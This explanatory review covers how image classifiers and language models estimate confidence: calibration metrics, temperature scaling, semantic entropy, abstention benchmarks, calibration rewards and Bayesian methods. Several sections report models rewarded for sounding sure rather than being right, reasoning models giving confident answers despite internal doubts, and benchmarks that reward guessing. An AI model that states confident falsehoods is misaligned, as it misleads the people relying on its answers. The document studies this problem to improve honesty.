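Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become less calibrated as they became more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no such general trend. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Vision Transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, were among the best. They remained among the best after temperature scaling, so the improvement was not only in their overall level of confidence.

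Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better calibrated on corrupted ones. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. One ResNet had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Since the two best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture was a major cause of the differences in calibration.

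With differences this small, measurement error starts to matter. Suppose a bin holds 25 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, all at 80% confidence. By chance alone, the measured accuracy will typically be about 6 points too high or too low. With 2,500 answers in the bin, the typical error is only 0.6 points. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Using fewer, wider bins reduces the error, but overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin then cancel out. In one of Minderer and colleagues' comparisons, more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

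Small differences in expected calibration error (ECE) may not matter much for decisions. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty as long as it declined no more than 70% of cases.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, extended the history to newer networks and found that the direction of the error had changed. They tested one pretrained network from each of six architectures on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Three architectures were established (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three were newer (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). Of the shifted versions, 95 came from applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. The other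 two were sets of real photographs: ImageNet-V2, which other researchers had collected later by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. Hekler and colleagues also retrained four of the architectures on four biomedical collections (breast ultrasounds, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays), which ranged from 780 to 109,309 images.

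On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every level, an ECE of 0.094 means that its average confidence is only about 77%. Hekler and colleagues present this as contradicting Minderer and colleagues, who had found that accuracy and calibration improved together. The disagreement looks smaller after temperature scaling, when ConvNeXt is slightly ahead on both accuracy and calibration. The overall level of confidence has become worse, but temperature scaling can correct it with a single number.

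Hekler and colleagues did not test what causes the underconfidence, but they list newer training techniques among the possible causes. One of these techniques splices two photographs together and splits the label between them. Training on many such images pushes a network's confidence less strongly towards 100%.

The biomedical results are evidence against explaining calibration by architecture alone. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four biomedical collections. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, every network became less accurate and less well calibrated, including the newer ones that had held up well on ImageNet. They conclude that this robustness came from extensive training on similar photographs, not from the networks' design. That seems the better explanation, and it implies that a hospital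 can't use a classifier's ImageNet results to infer how well it is calibrated on the hospital's own scans.

### Why a correction can fail after a shift

The newer networks' calibration seemed to improve under distribution shift. From the original ImageNet photographs to ImageNet-V2, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Accuracy fell for all six networks. A shift usually reduces accuracy more than confidence, which makes an overconfident network's calibration worse but an underconfident network's better. The improvement therefore came mostly from the drop in accuracy offsetting the newer networks' underconfidence, and it doesn't show that they detect when photographs are unfamiliar.

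Temperature scaling that corrects a network's confidence on familiar data can make it overconfident on unfamiliar data. Suppose a two-class network gives every familiar photograph 75% confidence but is right on 90% of them. A temperature of 0.5 corrects this by squaring the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. On foggy photographs, both accuracy and uncorrected confidence fall to 70%, so the uncorrected network is calibrated by chance. The same temperature changes those odds from 7 to 3 to 49 to 9, and the network gives 84% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time.

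EVA shows this pattern. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction, and the three more complex corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also raised it. For ConvNeXt, the corrections still helped on ImageNet-V2 but did harm on ImageNet-A. These results are not a reason to prefer an older network, because the newer networks still had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones under severe shifts.

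If a network is overconfident, the correction at least moves its confidence in the right direction. Suppose a network gives 90% confidence to familiar answers that are right 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which lowers the confidence to 75%. If fog then lowers accuracy to 55% and uncorrected confidence to 80%, the correction brings confidence down to 67%, leaving a gap of 12 points instead of 25. Hekler and colleagues found that correction still helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets of real shifted photographs, though less on the harder set.

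Temperature scaling sometimes does almost nothing because the network was already calibrated on familiar data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images, training only a new final layer for each. On clean images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04, so temperature scaling had little to correct. When they added artificial clouds, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the middle of five severity levels. At that level, the ECE reached 0.400 among the networks originally trained on satellite or aerial images, and temperature scaling left it at 0.403. Ovadia and colleagues had already reported this weakness in a 2019 comparison of methods. Even an ideal classifier would lose accuracy under heavy cloud, but its confidence would fall too.

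Lehmann and colleagues also found that the networks' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But Minderer and colleagues had found that the families with the best calibration on ordinary photographs also did best on shifted ones. The results may differ because the satellite networks' clean scores were so close together that their order meant little. Sixteen networks are also too few for a precise correlation. It is safer to choose a classifier by measuring calibration under the conditions expected in use, as Lehmann and colleagues recommend.

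*TrustMix* (2026) presents a correction that may be better and is also fitted only on familiar data. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs, it had the lowest ECE of the methods tested or was statistically tied for the lowest, though it improved cross-entropy less consistently. These tests used visible damage, and a network's confidence responds more to that than to new subtypes, so the method might do less well on clean images of unfamiliar things.

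Temperature scaling leaves much of the calibration error on such images because it applies the same temperature to every input. In the experiment with 25 broad categories, scaling fitted on familiar subtypes reduced ResNet-50's ECE from 0.025 to 0.014 on those subtypes, but only from 0.217 to 0.178 on the new ones. Su and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by fitting a separate temperature on photographs of the new subtypes. But using that temperature in practice would require a way to detect which photographs show something new.

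## How language models express confidence

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, so its confidence is easy to find. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, which doesn't directly give the probability that a claim is true. There are four common ways to estimate the model's confidence in a claim: compute it from the token probabilities, ask the model to state it, repeat the question and compare the answers, or train a small second model to predict errors from the first model's internal activity. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

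### The probability of a sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before it. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token sentence has a probability of about 35% and a 20-token sentence about 12%. Longer sentences get lower probabilities whether or not they are true.

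The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on the wording. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 35% of the time and "The capital is Canberra" 25% of the time. The model always names Canberra, yet no single sentence has a probability above 40%. The probability of the claim is the sum of the probabilities of every way of phrasing it, and most claims have far too many phrasings to add up.

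Even that sum would only be the probability that the model writes the claim. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, pushes this probability towards the claim's frequency in similar text. If most documents on a subject repeat a misconception, a well-trained model will give the misconception a high probability.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the answer has to be A, B, C or D, the probabilities of the four letters work like a classifier's softmax output. Much of the evidence that language models are calibrated comes from questions in this format, so it may not apply when a model writes a paragraph.

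Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model typically commits to an answer somewhere in its working. It then mostly copies that answer at the end, so the final answer's tokens get high probabilities even when the working is wrong.

Some companies don't give users the token probabilities. One substitute that takes little compute is to run the finished answer through a separate open model and use that model's probabilities. But as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may have learned different things.

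### Asking, repeating and probing

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, but the model generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text, and ordinary training does little to tie that number to accuracy.

Models also hedge without being asked, with words such as "probably". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well this hedging predicts errors. Models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. Using the wording to separate correct answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. When questions lacked a necessary detail, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the gap or the assumption the model had made to fill it.

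In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues combined words and probabilities to measure a model's confidence. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. This turns an open question into one with two options, so the probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, compares answers by meaning rather than wording. In the procedure that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, a program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then checks each pair of answers, and the program groups two answers together if each implies the other. The share of answers in a group is the estimated probability of that meaning, and semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of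 these shares.

Suppose someone asks a model "Where was this composer born?" ten times. It answers Vienna seven times, in various wordings, Graz twice and Linz once. Grouped by city, the answers have an entropy of 1.16 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers were Vienna and 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, if each were a different city.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that show where this method works and where it doesn't. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Because all three answers differ, their entropy is the highest possible, and the method would have flagged them as unreliable. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts the model answered 2 or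 3, when the right answer is 1. Answers that fall into two groups can't have more than 1 bit of entropy, which is less than in the composer example, where the majority may well be right. If the model had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero.

Semantic entropy therefore catches made-up answers that change from one attempt to the next, but misses errors that the model repeats. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) recommends it for detecting made-up statements, which the paper calls confabulations, and describes it as highly competitive at this task. Semantic entropy can also give false alarms. "Name a river in France" has many correct answers, so a model that knows French geography perfectly would still get a high score. All the samples also come from one set of weights, so they can't show what a second network, trained separately on the same data, would have answered.

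The method also requires a lot of computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 comparisons, in addition to generating the ten answers.

Estimating uncertainty with a linear probe takes much less computation than generating repeated answers. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score. Engineers usually choose the weights using answers that people have already marked right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains the probe to predict semantic entropy, which needs no marking. Once trained, the probe estimates the entropy from the hidden state alone. Because it learns to predict semantic entropy, it presumably also misses errors that the model repeats from answer to answer.

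### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers, according to the summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

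Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, use an argument similar to the one Błasiok and colleagues made for classifiers to explain why pretrained models are well calibrated. The simple adjustment here is to multiply the probability of every sentence above a probability threshold by the same factor. When this no longer lowers the loss, the total probability the model gives those sentences matches their real frequency. This is a weaker property than a low ECE because it involves only one threshold.

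A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Suppose the training text never mentions Ana's birthday. The best a pretrained model can do is spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, about 0.27% each. These probabilities are calibrated, but if the model has to write a date, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model makes false statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. The error rate is at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The bound builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, which is based on the idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, many more must be missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of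 birthdays wrong.

The birthday example also shows that a network's probabilities can describe more than chance. Ana's birthday is not random, so a spread over 365 dates is epistemic uncertainty, and a single network produces it in its ordinary output. Language models may be better at representing this uncertainty than small image classifiers because new documents keep containing facts they could not have predicted, and the loss is high whenever they are confidently wrong. However, a user who asks once sees only a single date, and would have to look at the probabilities or repeat the question to see the spread.

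Kalai and colleagues reject the common conclusion that false statements are inevitable, and they are right that the proof doesn't imply it. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator, and otherwise responded "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. The bound applies to models that imitate the distribution of text, and post-training can move a model away from imitation.

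Post-training often pushes language models towards overconfidence, partly because people who rate answers tend to prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how a model that learns from these ratings can earn more reward by sounding sure than by being right. Post-training can damage a model's token probabilities without making its other confidence signals equally unreliable. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated when they put their confidence in words than when researchers computed it from their token probabilities.

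### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues mostly blame developers' tests for the false statements that survive post-training. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer scores 0. A guess never scores worse than declining, however unlikely it is to be right.

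Scoring models only by their number of correct answers can have a large effect on rankings. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 of them right and scores 68, so it looks like the better model even though it has produced 32 false statements.

Penalizing errors reverses the models' ranking. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the guessing model scores 68 − 32 = 36 and the cautious one still scores 60. A guess with a 20% chance of being right now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points.

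Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 20% guess | Average score of an 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
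| 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold stated in the instructions. Such a model would score best at every threshold. Behavioural calibration can be tested without asking the model for a percentage, by comparing how often it answers and how often it errs as the threshold changes. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer at the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

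"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine of them grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but a response that admits ignorance may still score below one that contains false statements. The paper argues that adding more tests for false statements won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so it recommends that developers change those benchmarks.

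The argument about scores is arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks, since a benchmark score isn't a training signal. But companies compete on these scores, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually uses the same rule, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the argument is right, this kind of training should make models worse at declining to answer.

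### Questions that nobody could answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training data end, and some have no known answer. Others lack a crucial detail. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything except the final question from maths and science problems.

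The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem with the question. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

This share ranged from nearly 100% on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights. This is compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models are better calibrated, because choosing well among four options is a different skill from noticing that a question is defective.

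To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, the subjects of much of their training, and often invented details missing from the questions. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

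The Tülu 3 models provide more direct evidence, because their developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on human preferences mostly improved abstention, though abstention fell on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then reduced abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward is responsible. This fits the argument about guessing, since a model is never rewarded for declining if every training problem has an answer.

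The reasoning models frequently wrote down doubts in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. Instructions describing when to abstain also helped, without causing many needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if a paragraph of instructions makes a model decline more of the questions it should decline, at least part of the problem must be how the model uses information it already has.

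### How often leading models guess

Those models are now old. For newer ones, the best-known figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025, when all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The current version has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private, and models must answer them without search or other tools.

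The firm reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions that the model did not answer correctly

For GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, the rate was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In other words, when the model couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and mostly declined otherwise. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, had higher accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (Argon had a rate of 15% in September, apparently on an older version of the test.)

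The firm also publishes a combined score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures one can work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |

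Claude Opus 5.5 gives 17 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Argon and about 15 more wrong ones, so which model is better depends on how harmful wrong answers are for a given purpose. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, Opus scores 48 and Argon 46. If it subtracts three times as many, Opus scores about 13 and Argon about 42.

The hallucination rate measures how willing a model is to guess, not how well calibrated it is, because its formula does not include confidence. A perfectly calibrated model might have a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers them all and attaches "60%" to each answer, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 100%, because it declined none. If it declines them all, the rate is 0%. Its calibration is the same in both cases, and the combined score is higher for answering, at 20 points to 0.

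A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, ranks first on one Artificial Analysis list with a rate of 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Because the formula counts only wrong and declined answers, it can also mislead about how often a model's answers are wrong. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are wrong. One with 20 right, 16 wrong and 64 declined has a rate of 20%, although 44% of its answers are wrong.

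The rate is still useful alongside accuracy. The large gap between the Gemini models and their rivals shows that a leading model doesn't have to guess on half of the questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis has also started to do what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Its main ranking, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. The model that guessed on 40 questions and got 8 right would earn 6.8 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination. The cautious model would earn 6 and 5, for a total of 11.

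### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also change the reward used in training. Damani and colleagues had a model produce a confidence between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and used this reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

A model can be trained to report its confidence with a reward equal to correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between reported confidence and correctness. The Brier score is a proper loss, so the average reward for a given answer is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is 20%, reporting 20% gives an average reward of 0.04, while reporting 90% gives −0.45. When reports are accurate, the average reward is the square of the chance (0.2² = 0.04), so the model also gets more reward by finding answers that are more likely to be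 right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with cross-entropy brings back this problem. An answer with a 20% chance of being correct, reported with 20% confidence, would then receive 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would receive 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper loss whose penalties have a suitable upper limit, but cross-entropy penalties have no upper limit.

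The reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Multiplying their scores by 1 − t gives a right answer 1 − t points and a wrong one −t. If the model answers whenever its reported confidence exceeds t, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its average score is half of the reward above. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward of this form by averaging over thresholds. A model trained on it can serve users with very different tolerance for errors, because each can set a threshold after training.

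Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar tasks, including trivia, school maths and graduate-level science. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

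| Source of confidence | ECE, same task | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, same task | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Separate model trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
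| Stated, after calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy was 63% on the trained task and 54% on the unfamiliar ones. In both cases accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, as they would if the model always reported 100% confidence. An AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this. ECE on the trained task fell during training, but only because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, bringing it closer to the reported confidence.

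The calibration reward lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63% to 62%, and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task. On unfamiliar tasks, the ECE was 0.21, the lowest in the comparison but still high. An error of that size could mean, for example, that answers with 80% confidence are right only 59% of the time. The ranking of answers by confidence was almost as good on unfamiliar tasks as on the trained task, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69. The confidences could therefore still help a person choose which answers to check, but accepting every answer above 80% confidence would let through many more errors than expected.

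The token probabilities ranked answers on the trained task better than any other signal, though they were badly calibrated. A correction such as temperature scaling might fix much of the miscalibration on familiar questions. The linear probe's percentages were about right on average, but they barely differed between right and wrong answers.

A second experiment, with training on maths problems, was less encouraging. ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks, but AUROC was lower on the unfamiliar tasks (0.60) than on maths (0.67). A variant first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis had a lower ECE of 0.18 on the unfamiliar tasks, but its accuracy on them was 44%, compared with 51% without this step.

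The calibration reward accounted for most of the gain. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence, its ECE on the two-paragraph questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Other developers have built on the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning and applies a Brier score to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also rewards calibration in the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning before it reaches an answer.

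Damani and colleagues took all their measurements on one fairly small model, and larger ones may transfer the skill better. The model also remained inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks, where it often gave high confidence to contradictory answers. At most one of its different answers to a question could be right, so its confidences in them should have totaled no more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on the trained task but often higher on unfamiliar ones.

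## Averaging over many possible networks with Bayesian methods

The methods described so far are meant to produce a trustworthy confidence estimate from a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network instead approximates the average prediction over all settings, weighted by each setting's posterior probability. How well this works depends on the approximation and on what researchers assume about the weights before they see the data.

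### From prior to averaged prediction

A setting's posterior probability depends on its prior probability and on its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the correct labels of all the training examples together:

posterior probability of a setting = its likelihood × its prior probability ÷ the sum of that product over all settings

Suppose the training set has ten photographs, with every cat on a sofa and every dog on a lawn. There are only two candidate networks, one that relies on faces and one that relies on backgrounds, and each has a prior probability of 50%. The face network gives each correct label a probability of 95% and the background network gives it 90%, so their likelihoods are 0.95^10 = 0.60 and 0.90^10 = 0.35, and their posterior probabilities are 63% and 37%. For a new photograph of a cat on a lawn, the face network gives "cat" 95% and the background network gives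 it 10%. The averaged prediction is 0.63 × 95% + 0.37 × 10%, or 64%. If the training set had 100 photographs instead of ten, the posterior probability of the face network would be 99.6%, and the averaged prediction would be about 95%.

If both networks gave every training label a probability of 95%, their likelihoods would be equal. Adding any number of sofa photographs would then leave the posterior at 50–50, and the average for the cat on the lawn would be 52.5%. When two settings fit the data equally well, their relative weights depend only on the prior.

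The usual prior for a network is a separate Gaussian (a bell curve) for each weight, centred on zero. Ordinary training with weight decay searches for the single most probable setting of the weights under this prior. To approximate the average over all settings, researchers draw a sample of them from the posterior, which is the hard part, then run each one on the new input and take the mean of the predictions.

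### Four approximations and what they miss

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and requires no retraining. It measures how sharply the posterior falls off around the trained weights and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature. For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, this gives a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points, close to the exact 13. The approximation describes the posterior only near one peak. Engineers often simplify the curvature by ignoring how the weights interact.

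Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and uses gradient descent to find the member closest to the posterior. In the common mean-field version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian, so the approximation captures only one peak of the posterior and ignores any dependence between weights. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can overstate uncertainty in predictions as well as understate it, the error textbooks usually warn about.

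Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights have a prior variance of 1. It learns from 50 noisy examples (noise variance 1) in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal, either both 1 or both −1. These data determine the sum of the weights quite precisely but leave their difference completely open. Two independent Gaussians can't be narrow for the sum and wide for the difference, so the mean-field answer is a compromise:

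| New input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 (as in training) | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 (never seen) | 2.00 | 0.039 |

Mean-field inference is about twice as uncertain as it should be on the familiar input and about fifty times too certain on the unfamiliar one. It also fails to distinguish the two, which was the purpose of computing the posterior. Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression with this kind of prior, the method overstates the variance on average over the training inputs. In an extreme case with many inputs, it stays as uncertain about familiar data as it was before training. They prove this only for linear models, where the exact posterior is available for comparison.

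Monte Carlo dropout is based on dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every step. Engineers leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network perhaps 50 times and average the results. Every run uses part of the same trained network, so the average doesn't cover very different solutions. The engineer also sets the share of units that drop out, so this randomness doesn't automatically shrink as data accumulate.

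Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the real posterior. It treats each setting of the weights as a ball's position on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps and records where it ends up. A check sometimes rejects the new position, which corrects for errors from moving in steps. Over a long enough run, the recorded positions follow the posterior exactly. A run of practical length may miss some regions, and every small step requires a pass over the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient versions use a small batch of examples per step instead, which takes far less computation but biases the sample.

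### A ceiling on far-away confidence

A ReLU network trained in the ordinary way becomes almost certain far from its data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a Gaussian distribution over the weights limits the confidence of two-class ReLU networks. Applying the Gaussian to only the last layer's weights is enough.

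The last layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of the values from the layer before. If its weights are uncertain, the logit is uncertain too, with some mean and standard deviation (SD). Averaging the probability over that uncertainty gives approximately

confidence = sigmoid(mean ÷ √(1 + 0.39 × SD²))

where the mean is taken as positive and sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), the two-class version of softmax. Far from the data, the values that enter the last layer grow in proportion to distance, so the mean and the standard deviation of the logit both do as well. Once they are large, the 1 under the square root no longer matters and the distance cancels out. Confidence then tends to sigmoid(mean ÷ (0.627 × SD)).

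Suppose the mean logit is 4 at a distance of 1 and grows in proportion to distance.

| Distance | Single setting | SD of 1 per unit of distance | SD of 4 per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 99.3% | 82.7% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.8% | 83.1% |

The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but that limit can still be high. If the standard deviation were 1, a rule that sends answers below 95% confidence to a person would never send this network's answers on distant inputs. Lowering the limit to 60% would take a standard deviation of about 16, four times the mean. In this example, confidence also rises with distance until it levels off.

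The proof also doesn't require the Gaussian to be a posterior. Any Gaussian with some spread in every direction limits confidence, even one that an engineer makes up without looking at the data, so such a limit isn't evidence that a method measures how well the data support an answer. In the Laplace version, the engineer can lower the limit by choosing a wider prior, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs and may make the network underconfident there. Their proof covers classification with two classes, and they rely on experiments for more than two.

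The formula shrinks the logit without changing its sign, so every input keeps its label. A company can therefore add the correction to a finished classifier without losing accuracy.

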